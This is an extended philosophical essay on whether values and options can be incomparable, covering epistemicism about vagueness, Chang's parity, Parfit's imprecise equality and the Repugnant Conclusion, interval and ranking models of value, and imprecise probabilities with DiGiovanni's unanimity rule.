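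Flanigan and Halstead argued in 2018 that if epistemicism is true, options must be comparable. According to Dorr and colleagues, their argument uses the principle that a good thing is better than a thing that isn't good. This principle rules out some incomparability if "good" has a sharp cutoff. Suppose a career as a clarinettist becomes good at a salary of exactly $41,310, and two such careers differ by $10, one just above the cutoff and one just below. A career as a lawyer is better than the lower-paid clarinettist's if it is good, and worse than the higher-paid one's if it isn't, so it must be comparable with at least one of them.

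Chang finds it hard to believe that there is always a precise truth about whether one more dollar would make one career better than a very different one, though she allows that such precision might exist for baldness and heaps. Dorr and colleagues reply that a single correct way of weighing the goods in a career is no harder to believe in than a single cent that makes the difference between a career that is good and one that isn't. This is a fair reply to anyone who already accepts a cutoff for "good career".

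It is less clear what would fix an exact rate. Epistemicists commonly say that the way people use a word fixes its cutoff, in ways too complicated to trace. This is surprising but harmless for "bald". It is much stranger to suppose that the way people use words determines exactly how much of a hen's pain a human friendship makes up for. An epistemicist could say instead that the rate is a fact about value that doesn't depend on language, but then the usual explanation of why nobody can know the rate no longer applies.

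### Whether stipulation could settle a hard case

In *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?*, Chang develops her earlier point about coin tosses. If it is vague whether the actor Jason Statham is bald, we can settle the matter by stipulating that he is. But if we stipulate that a career in investment banking is better than one in interior design, how the two careers compare is as open as before. Chang calls what remains unsettled "resolutional remainder" and concludes that hard cases are not cases of vagueness.

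Some defenders of vagueness reply that people feel uneasy about stipulating an answer when the stakes are high. Chang answers that she means an open question rather than a feeling, and that the question stays open even when the stakes are low. A teacher who arbitrarily decides that Timmy's finger painting is more beautiful than Tommy's hasn't settled which is more beautiful, even if nobody cares.

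But stipulation can also fail to settle plainly vague cases. "Cruel" is vague when applied to cages, since we can enlarge a cage a millimetre at a time until keeping a hen in it is no longer cruel. If a regulator tossed a coin over a borderline cage, few people would think the toss settled whether it was cruel. The question may seem open because something important depends on the answer. Chang says that anyone who explains the remainder this way must also explain why moral vagueness differs from other vagueness, and that vagueness would then do little to explain why the comparison is hard.

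Dorr and colleagues give a more direct reply. They imagine a series of careers that alternates between two kinds and gradually improves, where neither of two neighbouring careers ever seems better than the other. For each pair of neighbours, we are also inclined to deny that one is a good career and the other isn't. But if we deny this at every step, the best career in the series is good only if the worst one is. This is a sorites paradox, so at least some of these denials reflect vagueness, and they seem to feel no different from the judgement that neither neighbour is better.

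Chang also doubts that Broome can always construct his row, since a small change may introduce a new kind of value, or improve one part of a career while making the whole worse. But she thinks her own row of sculptors avoids these problems, so this objection doesn't defend her main example against Broome.

### The logic of "better"

Dorr and colleagues argue that comparability, like transitivity, follows from the way comparative words work in general. If someone invents the word "glof" and truthfully tells us that John is glofer than Mary and Mary is glofer than Fred, we know that John is glofer than Fred without knowing what "glof" means. In their view, we can also know that if two things are both glof to some degree, either they are equally glof or one is glofer than the other. The principle doesn't require the Eiffel Tower and the square root of two to be comparable in height, because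 the square root of two has no height. Parity would violate the principle just as incomparability would, so the argument counts against Chang's view as well as Raz's.

Their first kind of evidence is a set of inferences that people make without hesitation, such as "Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's, so Kyle's is better". Similarly, if Alex didn't have more fun than Sam, people conclude that Sam had at least as much fun. If the two papers were incomparable, Taylor's would not be as good as Kyle's, but Kyle's would not be better either, so the first inference would fail. Most relations don't support such inferences. For example, people who learn that a carburettor isn't part of a computer don't infer that the computer is part of the carburettor.

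An opponent could say that people who use "better" assume that the things they are discussing are comparable. Dorr and colleagues test this with the remark that even if Taylor's paper is better than Kyle's, she will only get an A−. The remark sounds fine when one paper is better written and the other more accurate, and it would be bizarre to object that the speaker had assumed the papers were comparable.

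The evidence is weaker for more formal wording. Dorr and colleagues concede that "It is not the case that Taylor's paper is as good as Kyle's" less obviously implies that Kyle's is better. They reply that valid inferences needn't seem valid, and that people may hear the formal sentence as a refusal to assert something. But philosophers who believe in incomparability usually mean what the formal sentence literally says.

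The authors explain away the opposing intuitions as vagueness. When people say that neither of two comedians is funnier and that they aren't equally funny, they mean that none of the three relations *definitely* holds, just as someone might say that a man is neither bald nor not bald. This also answers the small-improvement argument. On every way of making the comparison precise, at least one of the argument's premises is false, but no single premise is false on all of them, so each can seem acceptable.

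### Good careers and careers that are not good

The second kind of evidence is the principle that a good thing is better than a thing that isn't good, just as Kara is healthier than Sam if Kara is healthy and Sam is not. Dorr and colleagues call this principle Strong Monotonicity and argue that, although it seems obvious, it leads to absurd results if incomparability is widespread.

Suppose that two careers as a clarinettist, $10 apart, are both incomparable with some career as a lawyer. There is no reason for this to happen only at one salary, so every two clarinettists' careers $10 apart should have some legal career that is incomparable with both. The reasoning in the epistemicist's case then implies that no two clarinettists' careers $10 apart can lie on opposite sides of the line between good and not good. So either all the careers in the series are good or none is, which is absurd.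 The argument doesn't need epistemicism, only the assumption that every career is either good or not good, even if "good" is vague.

A believer in incomparability could say that nothing is incomparable with careers on both sides of the line. But similar principles seem to hold for "very good", "extremely good" and "one of the best". Each would add another line with the same restriction, and together they would rule out almost all incomparability.

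The alternative is to reject Strong Monotonicity. Dorr and colleagues note that Johan Gustafsson rejects it for "good" because, given some further assumptions about value, it conflicts with incomparability. *In defense of value incomparability* (Carlson and Risberg 2025) also responds to the arguments from this principle and defends the possibility that some things are incomparable in value.

Boot's career example shows that rejecting the principle is at least consistent. Suppose a career is good if it is at least as good as one that scores 7 for both salary and environment, and that the acceptable rates again run from ½ to 2. A career that scores 11 and 5 is good, because its total is at least as high as the benchmark's at every rate. Career B, with 5 and 10, is not good, because at a rate of ½ it scores 10 and the benchmark scores 10.5. Yet at a rate of 2, B scores 25 and the first career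 scores 21, so the first career isn't better than B. Anything at least as good as a good career is still good in this ranking.

The drawback is that we must call B "not good" when it would be more natural to say that it is good in some ways and not others. Dorr and colleagues can fairly say that ordinary speakers don't use "good" like this. But they also allow people to give comparative words special meanings, as logicians do when they call one claim "stronger" than another that it entails. An ethicist could similarly define "better" as "better at every acceptable rate". That relation leaves some pairs unranked, and we can't tell from English grammar whether it or the ordinary one should guide our choices.

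### Choosing when the ranking is vague

Suppose a government must choose between two health programmes, and it is indeterminate which would lead to the better history. If a choice is justified only when the chosen option is at least as good as the alternative, then on a complete but vague ranking at least one choice is justified, although it may be indeterminate which. Under incomparability, neither choice would be. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2021), in *Consequences of comparability*, argue that there is almost always a single thing we ought to do. But knowing that it exists is little help to a chooser who can't tell what it is. Robert Williams, whom Chang quotes, thinks that people resolve such indeterminacy by making a judgement call "randomly and groundlessly". Choosers can still rule out any option that is worse than another on every sharpening.

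An epistemicist can go further and assign probabilities to which option is better, because on this view there is a fact about it. Suppose we are equally confident in every rate from ½ to 2 units of salary per unit of environment. The average rate is 1.25, so career B has an expected score of 17.5 and career A has 16.25. If we are instead equally confident in every rate from ½ to 2 units of *environment* per unit of *salary*, A scores 17.5 and B scores 16.25. So the epistemicist needs a reason to spread confidence in one way rather than the other.

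Vagueness also restricts which choices a person can permissibly make in sequence. In Chang's example, someone chooses interior design over a banking job with an annual bonus, then gives up design for the same banking job without the bonus. Each choice seems permissible, but the person ends up with a worse job than the one they first turned down. Chang calls this "normative leakage". If the ranking is vague, at least one of the choices was a mistake, because no sharpening ranks design at least as high as banking with the bonus and no higher than banking without it. Broome accepts this, and writes that such a person "necessarily does something wrong".

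Chang thinks this counts against vagueness. She argues that if one option were always at least as good as the other, people could only discover what they had most reason to do, whereas hard cases let them decide what kind of life to lead, and change their minds even at some loss. This account is appealing for careers but less convincing for choices between world states. If a government swaps one programme for another, and then swaps that for a slightly worse version of the first, it leaves everyone with a worse history than it could have brought about. It can avoid this by refusing any option that is definitely worse than one it has already turned down.

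## Value as a range

A comparison may lack an exact answer even when we know all the facts and no word is vague. Parfit (2016), in *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, held that value itself is often imprecise. An ordeal may be twice as bad as another that is equally intense but half as long. But when two ordeals differ greatly in both length and intensity, Parfit thought that no scale determines how much extra length makes up for less intensity. He also denied that five minutes of ecstasy could be exactly 7.6 times better than ten hours of amusement.

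This is a problem for hedonists as well as people who think welfare has several components. Grilo compares pains by multiplying their intensity by their duration, so he assumes that doubling a pain's duration exactly offsets halving its intensity. Parfit would deny that there is any exact rate at which intensity trades off against duration.

### Imprecise equality

Parfit calls two things imprecisely equally good if neither is better than the other, but some third thing could be better or worse than one of them without being better or worse than the other. For example, your life as a fairly successful writer might be neither better nor worse than your life as a doctor. Life as a slightly more successful writer would be better than life as a fairly successful one, but might still be neither better nor worse than life as a doctor. "Not worse than" is therefore not transitive. The fairly successful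 writer's life is not worse than the doctor's, and the doctor's is not worse than the more successful writer's, but the fairly successful writer's life is worse than the more successful writer's.

Parfit thought people resist this idea because they picture goodness as a position on a line. If one thing starts out better than another and smoothly deteriorates until it is worse, then on a line it must pass through a point where the two are exactly equal. He thought very different things could never be exactly equal, so the picture must be wrong. Bach was clearly a greater genius than many bad scientists, and Einstein than many bad composers, but it doesn't follow that Bach and Einstein could have been precisely equal in genius.

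One way to model imprecise value is to replace the point on the line with a range, though Parfit didn't do this himself. He thought even an "imprecise amount" of value was a confused idea, because the concept of an amount implies precision, and a range from 3 to 5 has two exact ends. The models below are other people's attempts to describe the kind of structure he had in mind.

Chang argues in *Parity, Imprecise Comparability, and the Repugnant Conclusion* that imprecise equality isn't a kind of equality. Something imprecisely better is still better, but equality is transitive and imprecise equality is not, as the example of the writer and the doctor shows. She concludes that Parfit had found a fourth relation and should call it parity. On her reading, he gave up the assumption that differences in value always come in units, but still assumed that there are only three basic relations. Chang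 gives up both assumptions. She also thinks that very different things can sometimes be plainly equal. If enjoyment is crude enough, coffee with whiskey and coffee with chocolate might be equally enjoyable, and any noticeable improvement in one would then make it the better drink.

Chang describes parity as a difference that has a size but no direction. Carlson (2007), in *Parity Defined in Terms of Betterness*, finds this account obscure and defines parity using only the relation "better than".

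### One range for each item

The simplest model gives each item a range of values instead of a single number. A meal's deliciousness, for instance, might be anywhere from 3 to 5. Joshua Gert proposed that one item is better than another only if its whole range is above the other's. Chang's *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice* (2005) gives two short proofs that this rule fails.

The first is that every meal is exactly as good as itself. But a meal's range overlaps with itself, and under Gert's rule, items with overlapping ranges are never equally good.

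For the second, suppose one meal's value ranges from 3 to 6 and another's from 2 to 5. The ranges overlap, so neither meal is better. Under Gert's rule, a better version of the first meal must have a range entirely above 6. That range is also entirely above 5, so any improvement to the first meal makes it better than the second. But if two items are on a par, a slightly improved version of one need not be better than the other.

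Chang then proves that, given some plausible assumptions, only one rule for comparing ranges allows parity. Under this rule, one item is better than another if neither end of its range is lower than the other's and at least one end is higher. Items with the same range are equally good. Two items are on a par if one range lies strictly inside the other.

Her counterexample to this rule uses fruit juice. Suppose that apple, orange and pineapple juice are on a par in taste, and that mixing any two makes a drink that tastes better than either ingredient but not better than the third juice. Under the rule, the three juices must have ranges that fit inside one another, such as 0 to 10 for apple, 2 to 8 for orange and 4 to 6 for pineapple. To be better than both its ingredients, a mixture of apple and pineapple must have a range that starts at 4 or higher and ends at 10 or higher. The mixture is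 then also better than orange juice. The same thing happens whichever juice has the middle range, so the rule excludes a pattern of tastes that seems possible.

Separate ranges leave out how the values of two items vary together. If a meal's value is anywhere from 3 to 6, a slightly better version might have a value from 3.1 to 6.1. The ranges overlap almost completely, although the second meal may be better by exactly 0.1 wherever the first meal's value falls in its range. To represent this, we need a range for the *difference* between the two values.

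### Permissible preferences

Rabinowicz's account of parity supplies what separate ranges leave out. On this account, two items are on a par if we may rationally prefer either. *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion* (Hájek and Rabinowicz 2021) considers all the permissible rankings of a set of items. One item is better than another if it is higher in every permissible ranking, and two items are equally good if they are tied in every one. If the rankings disagree about a pair, neither item is better and they aren't equally good. Permissible rankings typically disagree because they give different weights to the things that matter.

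Three rankings are enough for the juice example. Each ranking favours one fruit and puts every drink that contains it above every drink that doesn't. If two drinks both contain that fruit, or both lack it, the ranking puts mixtures above single juices. All three rankings then put a mixture of apple and orange above apple juice and above orange juice, but the ranking that favours pineapple puts pineapple juice above the mixture.

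If each permissible ranking also assigns numbers to the items, the difference between two items has one value per ranking, and these values form a range. With the same acceptable rates between salary and environment as before, the total for Boot's career A minus the total for career B ranges from +2.5 at the lowest rate to −5 at the highest. Because the range includes both positive and negative numbers, the pair is unranked. If A's salary rises by 0.1, the range becomes +2.6 to −4.9, and the pair is still unranked. But the improved career is better than the original A by exactly 0.1 at every rate.

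Rabinowicz's model allows many more value relations than Chang's four. Given two items, someone might prefer the first, prefer the second, be indifferent, or have no attitude. At least one of these must be permissible, which leaves 15 possible combinations of permissible attitudes, though Rabinowicz allows that some may never occur. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Johan Gustafsson argues that Chang's argument for a fourth value relation would equally support a fourth preference relation. If so, the model leaves out a kind of preference.

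### Adding ranges along a chain

Michael St. Jules uses ranges of differences to compare welfare across different brains. If two brains are identical, each state of one matches a state of the other, so comparing pains across them is no harder than comparing two pains in one brain. Now suppose the brains differ only in that some of the second brain's neurons that contribute to unpleasantness are less sensitive or missing. If both brains receive the same painful input, the second brain's pain is probably no worse than the first's. We can put a limit on how much milder it could be by finding a state of the first brain that is milder still. Perhaps the change in unpleasantness from the first brain to the second is between −0.01 and 0, and there is no fact about exactly where.

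St. Jules proposes linking very different brains through a series of such changes, some of them passing through brains that have never existed, and combining the bounds. To combine two steps, we add the lower bounds together and the upper bounds together:

[a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]

Suppose that the change from brain X to brain Y raises unpleasantness by 1 to 4 units, and the change from Y to Z lowers it by 1 to 4 units:

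1. From X to Y, the change is between +1 and +4, so Y's pain is worse than X's.
2. From Y to Z, the change is between −4 and −1, so Z's pain is milder than Y's.
3. From X to Z, the change is therefore between 1 − 4 = −3 and 4 − 1 = +3.

Each brain's pain is comparable with the next brain's, but if the imprecision in the two steps is independent, X's pain is neither worse than Z's, nor milder, nor exactly as bad. Similarly, neighbouring points on the hill are comparable, but some distant ones are not.

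The result is different if the two ranges are linked. If the second change reverses the first, Z is the same as X and the total change is exactly 0, although the formula still gives −3 to +3. If the second change always removes 90% of what the first added, the total change is between +0.1 and +0.4, so Z's pain is definitely worse than X's. In both cases the formula's bounds are correct but much too wide. A chain with wide bounds is therefore not enough to show that two brains are incomparable, because a different chain between the same brains might give tighter bounds.

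Long chains don't always make the direction of a difference unclear, either. After 1,000 independent pairs of steps like these, the total is between −3,000 and +3,000, so it could be positive or negative. But 2,000 steps of +1 to +4 give a total between +2,000 and +8,000, which is clearly positive even though its size is very imprecise.

Grilo replied to St. Jules that he agrees comparisons become more uncertain as organisms become more different. But he thinks the distribution representing an organism's welfare just keeps widening, with no point at which comparison goes from extremely difficult to impossible. For illustration, he suggested that his own welfare at that moment might be 0.5 to 1.5 times that of a random awake human, and a random nematode's might be 10⁻¹⁷ to 1 times. The 10⁻¹⁷ is roughly the square of the ratio of a nematode's neuron count to a human's.

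Grilo is right that the widening is gradual, but this doesn't show that comparability never ends. He has in mind a probability distribution over an exact but unknown number. Such a distribution usually has an average, and any two averages can be compared. If there is no exact number and no probabilities within the range, there is no average to compare. A very slight widening of the range, from between +0.1 and +6 to between −0.1 and +6.2, can then make a ranked pair unranked. The point where this happens may be vague.

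St. Jules answered that the nematode's range could extend down to 0, because nematodes don't meet some standards for sentience. Even the tiny difference between 10⁻¹⁷ and 0 is important. On Grilo's figures, 10²⁰ nematodes have at least 1,000 times as much welfare as one human. If the range includes 0, no number of nematodes would definitely have more welfare than one human.

### From a few happy people to a vast drab population

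Parfit used imprecision to answer a chain argument about populations. The Repugnant Conclusion, which most philosophers find very hard to believe, is that for any population of people with excellent lives, some much larger population would be better even though everyone in it had a life barely worth living. Ten billion people with a welfare of 100 each have a total of one trillion units. Two trillion people with a welfare of 1 each have twice as much, so anyone who ranks populations by total welfare must say the second is better.

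It also follows from premises that don't mention total welfare. Arrhenius and Stefánsson (2024), in *Incommensurability, the sequence argument, and the Pareto principle*, set out the argument roughly like this:

1. For any number of people at one positive level of welfare, some larger number at a slightly lower level would be better.
2. A finite series of slight differences links any two levels of welfare.
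3. "Better than" is transitive.
4. Therefore the Repugnant Conclusion is true.

Grilo's argument relies on the doubtful assumption that comparability is transitive, while this one relies only on the transitivity of "better than". Temkin rejects even that, but most of his critics would rather reject the first premise.

Parfit points out that a similar chain leads from humans back through their evolutionary ancestors to the earliest sentient animals. If the first premise held at every step, the existence of enough animals with slight pleasures, like those of lizards basking in the sun, would be better than the existence of many humans living the best possible human lives. Parfit found this repugnant too, but Grilo accepts a similar conclusion about cold nematodes and torture.

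Parfit rejects the first premise. If value were precise, he would have to say that at some level of quality, a slight loss outweighs *any* gain in numbers, which is hard to believe. Imprecision lets him say instead that the larger population, however large, is at best imprecisely equal in value to the smaller one. Since imprecise equality isn't transitive, a long series of such steps can still end in a population that is worse than the first.

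One unranked step is enough to block the Repugnant Conclusion, because it breaks the chain of improvements. But it doesn't allow the last population, Z, to be *worse* than the first, A, as Parfit believed it was. Suppose every step is an improvement except the one from M to N, which are unranked. Then M is at least as good as A, and Z is at least as good as N. If Z were worse than A, N would be worse than M, which contradicts their being unranked. According to Hájek and Rabinowicz, Toby Handfield proved this in 2014 and also showed that two unranked steps avoid the inconsistency.

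Hájek and Rabinowicz give an example with four populations, each larger than the one before. People in the first spend their lives listening to Bach, in the second to Strauss, in the third to the saxophonist Kenny G, and in the fourth to the local army band. On every permissible ranking, music turns into muzak somewhere in this series and no gain in numbers makes up for that loss, but the point where this happens differs between rankings.

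| Where muzak begins | Populations from best to worst |
|---|---|
| Army band | Kenny G, Strauss, Bach, army band |
| Kenny G | Strauss, Bach, army band, Kenny G |
| Strauss | Bach, army band, Kenny G, Strauss |

At each step, two of the three rankings place the larger population higher, yet all three place Bach above the army band. In a series of 101 populations built in the same way, 99% of the rankings place each later population above the one before it, yet every ranking places the last population below the first. Hájek and Rabinowicz call the later population in each of these steps "almost better" than the one before. They think people accept the first premise because they mistake "almost better" for "better". This explains why people see an improvement at each step and hardly ever a change for the worse, which Parfit's account doesn't explain.

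### What it costs to block the chain

Modest imprecision doesn't block the argument. Suppose a life at each level is worth between 0.9 and 0.99 times as much as a life at the level above, and there is no more exact figure. A population 1.2 times as large at the next level down is then better on every acceptable figure, since even the lowest gives 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08. After 100 such steps, the population is about 83 million times as large as the first and definitely better. Avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion requires a step at which the larger population isn't better, however many people it contains. If we measure populations by adding up lives, the range for a slightly worse life would have to extend down to 0, like St. Jules's range for nematodes. Such a range is less plausible for a person whose life is only slightly worse than an excellent one than it is for a nematode.

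Handfield and Rabinowicz (2018), in *Incommensurability and vagueness in spectrum arguments*, raise this kind of objection using a series of pains, each milder but longer than the one before. They agree that unranked neighbours formally block the argument. But in its typical form, where the first pain is radically worse than the last, the neighbours must be what they call radically incommensurable, which they consider a significant drawback. The view that it is merely vague which neighbour is worse has the same drawback, because the vagueness must be radical too. Thomas (2021), in *Are Spectrum Arguments Defused by Vagueness?*, nevertheless thinks that vagueness may often be the most natural diagnosis of such arguments.

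The theory still has sharp thresholds. In the music example, each permissible ranking has a point at which no number of slightly worse lives is enough to make up for the drop in quality. This is the abrupt break that Parfit found hard to believe, and imprecision only means that nobody has to put it in a particular place. Hájek and Rabinowicz show that such a break is unavoidable if every permissible ranking is complete and transitive and puts the last population below the first. They could allow permissible rankings to leave some populations unranked against each other, but they think those gaps would need explaining.

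Chang thinks parity can block the argument without the claim that some lives are better than any number of lesser ones. For example, a very large middle-class population might be better than some upper-middle-class population, even if several populations along the way are on a par. This view is more moderate, but it requires that, at some step, the first premise is false for populations of every size. Otherwise, a large enough population at the next level would always be better, and a defender of the Repugnant Conclusion could choose larger numbers.

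Parfit raised a harder version of the argument. In world A, some number of people have a welfare of 100. In a second world, the same number have 101, and a million times as many others have 95. World B has as many people as the second world, all at 99. The second world seems better than A, because the same number of people have higher welfare and many others have excellent lives. B seems better than the second world, because for every person who loses 2 units, a million people gain 4, and everyone is equal. So B is better than A, and we can repeat the argument at lower and lower levels.

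To avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, Parfit claims that B and the second world are only imprecisely equally good, since the best lives in B are slightly worse. He admits that this claim isn't plausible in itself, but thinks it is easier to accept than the Repugnant Conclusion. That is a reasonable way to choose between two unattractive claims, but it gives no reason to accept imprecision to anyone who doesn't already find the Repugnant Conclusion harder to accept.

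Arrhenius and Stefánsson argue that Hájek and Rabinowicz's version has a further problem. Another argument reaches the Repugnant Conclusion from weaker and more compelling premises. In their view, the theory can block this argument in a principled way only by allowing people to give implausibly great weight to the badness of inequality. It would then have to allow that one population is not worse than another of the same size, even though everyone in the second is better off than anyone in the first. Suppose everyone in one population has a welfare of 50, while half the people in another have 51 and half have 100. The second seems clearly better, but if inequality could count for enough, some permissible ranking might put the first higher, and the pair would be unranked.

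Hájek and Rabinowicz could try to answer this second argument without giving inequality so much weight. In their objection, Arrhenius and Stefánsson assume that Hájek and Rabinowicz want an answer that still relies on imprecision. If the new answer also avoided the Repugnant Conclusion without leaving any populations unranked, there would be no need to appeal to imprecision.

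## Expected value with a set of probabilities

Even if, contrary to what Parfit thought, every outcome has one exact welfare, some world states could still be incomparable in expected welfare. Expected welfare also depends on probabilities, and our evidence may not support exact ones.

### When evidence doesn't fix a probability

Some evidence supports a fairly exact probability. In *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp*, Elga (2010) describes a biased coin that landed heads in 83% of thousands of tosses, with no pattern in the results. You should be about 83% confident that it will land heads next time. In *Ambiguous Decisions in Bayesianism and Imprecise Probability*, Radzvilas, Peden and De Pretis use the example of throwing an unfamiliar object shaped somewhat like a gömböc (a rounded solid that rights itself when tipped over). You don't know how it will roll, so it is harder to say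 how confident you should be that it will land on one marked side rather than the other.

In *You probably already like imprecise probabilities*, Clifton imagines asking a friend about the chance of rain tomorrow and getting the answer "0.50496847". Most people would find this silly, and Clifton thinks such exact beliefs would be unreasonable for many real questions. A defender of exact probabilities could reply that the friend does have an exact degree of confidence and just can't know its eighth digit.

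This reply doesn't address DiGiovanni's (2025) claim, in *Should you go with your best guess?*, that our evidence and the principles of good reasoning may not single out an exact probability. He doesn't mean that we would settle on one if we thought for longer, or that there is an ideal probability that we can't estimate reliably.

One such principle is to treat possibilities as equally likely if we have no reason to favour any of them. This works for a fair coin, but it often gives different answers when we describe the same possibilities differently. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen imagined a factory that makes cubes with sides between 0 and 1 unit long. If all lengths are equally likely, the probability that the next cube's sides are no longer than ½ is ½. But a cube with sides of ½ has faces with an area of ¼ and a volume of ⅛, so the probability is ¼ if all areas are equally likely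 and ⅛ if all volumes are. *Should you go with your best guess?* suggests that a range may be more justified here than any one of these numbers.

Evidence can also point in different directions, with no clear way to weigh it up. DiGiovanni's example is whether a campaign to pause AI development would reduce the risk of human extinction. A pause might give safety researchers time to catch up, or it might give reckless developers time to overtake careful ones. Suppose someone has thought hard about this and can't say whether the campaign is more likely to reduce the risk or increase it. She gives a little weight to an open letter supporting a pause, which nearly 34,000 people have signed, and then learns that the number has risen to 40,000. If she had thought the two outcomes exactly equally likely, the new signatures should make her think that the campaign is more likely to reduce the risk.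 But DiGiovanni thinks that someone who couldn't say which was more likely can reasonably remain unable to say after learning of the new signatures.

This applies the small-improvement test to likelihood instead of value, and critics can object to it in the same way. Someone who believes in exact probabilities will say that the new signatures should make her very slightly more confident in the pause, even if she can't feel the difference.

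### From one function to a set

A probability function assigns a probability to every possibility. A representor is a set of such functions, each of which is an acceptable way of weighing the evidence. One event is at least as likely as another if every function in the set gives it at least as high a probability. If some functions give the first event a higher probability and others give the second a higher probability, neither event is more likely, and they aren't equally likely.

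So the dispute about probability is also about completeness. According to *Should you go with your best guess?*, comparisons of likelihood that are complete, transitive and meet a few other conditions can be represented by a single probability function. Richard Bradley has shown that if we drop completeness and add a further coherence requirement, the comparisons can be represented by a set of functions instead.

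One objection is that the ends of a range are as arbitrary as a single number. If the evidence doesn't favour 0.5 over 0.45, it probably doesn't favour a range from 0.4 to 0.6 over one from 0.39 to 0.61 either. DiGiovanni accepts this. He thinks our beliefs are too vague for any exact model, and that a representor is just a less bad model than a single probability function. This is reasonable, but it means that the model will sometimes have a sharp line between comparable and incomparable options where none exists.

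Another objection is that we could average the functions. If we give equal weight to 0.4 and 0.6, the average is 0.5, and every comparison has an answer again. DiGiovanni replies that the weights would need a justification too. Equal weights can depend on how we divide up the possibilities, as in the cube factory, and our intuitions about which functions are more plausible may conflict as much as the original evidence did. Someone can name a number when she has to without believing it. This reply depends on the evidence not favouring any set of weights, and critics who think that it always favours one set at least slightly won't accept that. Elga argues on other grounds that a perfectly rational person always has exact probabilities.

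### The unanimity rule

Each function in a representor gives an action its own expected value, so the action has a set of expected values instead of one. DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, compares actions by requiring the functions to be unanimous. If EVₚ(A) is the expected value of A according to function p, then:

- A is better than B if EVₚ(A) > EVₚ(B) for every p in the representor.
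- A and B are equally good if EVₚ(A) = EVₚ(B) for every p.
- A and B are incomparable if neither is better and they aren't equally good.

Suppose the representor contains just two functions, which give some event probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6. Gamble A pays 10 units of welfare if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so its expected value is 4 on the first function and 6 on the second. The table compares A with four alternatives.

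| Option | Expected value at 0.4 | Expected value at 0.6 | Compared with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.99 for certain | 3.99 | 3.99 | Worse |
| 4.01 for certain | 4.01 | 4.01 | Incomparable |
| A, plus 10⁻⁶ in every case | 4.000001 | 6.000001 | Better |
| A, plus 10⁻⁶ if the event happens and minus 10⁻⁶ if it doesn't | 3.9999998 | 6.0000002 | Incomparable |

Some options can still be compared when probabilities are imprecise. The third option is better than A by exactly a millionth of a unit on both probability functions, even though the value of A is very imprecise.

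The first two options violate the preservation premise. A sure 3.99 is comparable with A, but raising it by 0.02 makes the two incomparable. The increase could be as small as we like, provided it crosses the boundary at 4.

The last option violates the neighbour premise too. It adds a tiny side bet to A, so whatever happens, the result differs from A's by only a millionth of a unit. If the side bet has a stake of δ and the event has probability p, the bet changes the expected value by

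pδ − (1 − p)δ = (2p − 1)δ

This is −0.2δ when p is 0.4 and +0.2δ when p is 0.6. A smaller stake brings both numbers closer to zero, but one stays negative and the other positive, so even with a stake of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, A with the side bet is incomparable with A without it. The *actual* welfare of the two options is always comparable, since the side bet is either won or lost.

Even options this similar can be incomparable, though many people will find that strange, because comparability depends on whether we can say which option is better, if either is, and not on the size of the difference. On either probability function, choosing the wrong option lowers expected welfare by at most a fifth of a millionth of a unit, so almost nothing is at stake, but that doesn't tell us whether the side bet is good or bad.

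The rule has an odd result at the boundary. A sure 4 matches A on one function and is worse on the other, so the rule makes the two incomparable, although no function favours the sure 4. We could avoid this by counting A as at least as good as B if no function gives A a lower expected value than B. A would then be better than a sure 4, and the comparisons in the table would stay the same. With two functions, the two expected values play the role that pleasure and friendship played earlier. The original rule satisfies Schmeidler's open conditions and the revised one satisfies his closed conditions, but neither satisfies both, because his theorem implies that no incomplete ranking can.

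One could also read the functions as sharpenings of "better in expectation". Then, as on Broome's view, one of the three ordinary relations would hold between A and a sure 4.01, but it would be indeterminate which. DiGiovanni often uses the word "indeterminate", but he explains that if it is indeterminate whether one event is more likely than, less likely than or as likely as another, the answer is "none of the above". His view is therefore one of incomparability.

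### Moving an electron

Grilo put a version of his tiny-steps argument to DiGiovanni in a comment. This time he started with two identical states of the world. He asked whether moving an electron in one of them by 10⁻¹⁰⁰ m could make their expected welfare incomparable, and he thought it could not.

DiGiovanni replied with an argument that starts from exact expected values:

1. If two actions have exact expected values, a tiny change in the expected location of electrons can flip the difference between them from slightly positive to slightly negative.
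2. If the difference is a range, a tiny change can therefore flip its lower end from slightly positive to slightly negative.
3. Two actions are incomparable if the range of differences between them crosses zero.
4. It is therefore unsurprising that a tiny change can make two comparable actions incomparable.

In the table, the expected value of A minus a sure payment of 3.99 is between 0.01 and 2.01, so A is better. If the sure payment is 4.01, the difference is between −0.01 and 1.99. The lower end of the range has moved past zero, so the two are incomparable. Someone who accepts that a tiny change can turn the better of two actions into the worse one has little reason to be shocked that it can also make them incomparable.

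But the argument doesn't show that the difference is ever a range. Someone who believes in exact probabilities can accept the first step and say that crossing zero only turns "better" into "equally good" or "worse". DiGiovanni's argument removes an objection to imprecise expected values, but people need another reason to believe in them, such as the cube factory or the conflicting evidence about a pause.

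Grilo asked about two nearly identical states, but DiGiovanni's argument shows that a tiny change to one action can make it incomparable with another action, which may be very different. This refutes the preservation premise, and so defeats the argument that uses tiny steps to show that all states are comparable. Showing that a state can be incomparable with a nearly identical one requires something like the side bet.

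Whether moving an electron is like a side bet depends on what we mean by a state. If the states are whole histories that differ only in the position of one electron, nobody's welfare need differ, and the histories are equally good. If they are momentary states, the move might eventually change the weather, and then who meets whom and which children are born, so welfare could change by much more than a millionth of a unit. But we usually have no reason to think that moving an electron to the left would be better than moving it to the right. Every reasonable probability function might therefore give the move an expected effect of zero, and the two states would be equally good in expectation. Grilo's intuition about the electron could be right even if the neighbour premise is false in other cases.

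### Two identical states

Grilo objected to DiGiovanni's third step. He imagined two states that are exactly the same, each with an expected welfare between −1 and 1. To find the range of differences, he subtracted the highest value of one from the lowest value of the other, and then the lowest from the highest:

[−1, 1] − [−1, 1] = [−1 − 1, 1 − (−1)] = [−2, 2]

This range crosses zero, so the two states would be incomparable. Grilo thought it obvious that they are comparable and exactly as good as each other.

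He is right about the states, and a theory that compared them by subtracting ranges would be wrong. Chang's first objection to Gert's rule was similar. DiGiovanni answered that both ranges come from the same representor, so we must take the difference on each function separately:

{EVₚ(A) − EVₚ(B) : p in the representor}

Each function gives two identical states the same value, such as −1 for both or 1 for both. The difference is therefore 0 on every function, so the states are equally good. Subtracting the ranges gives the wrong answer because it compares one state's value on one function with the other state's value on a different function.

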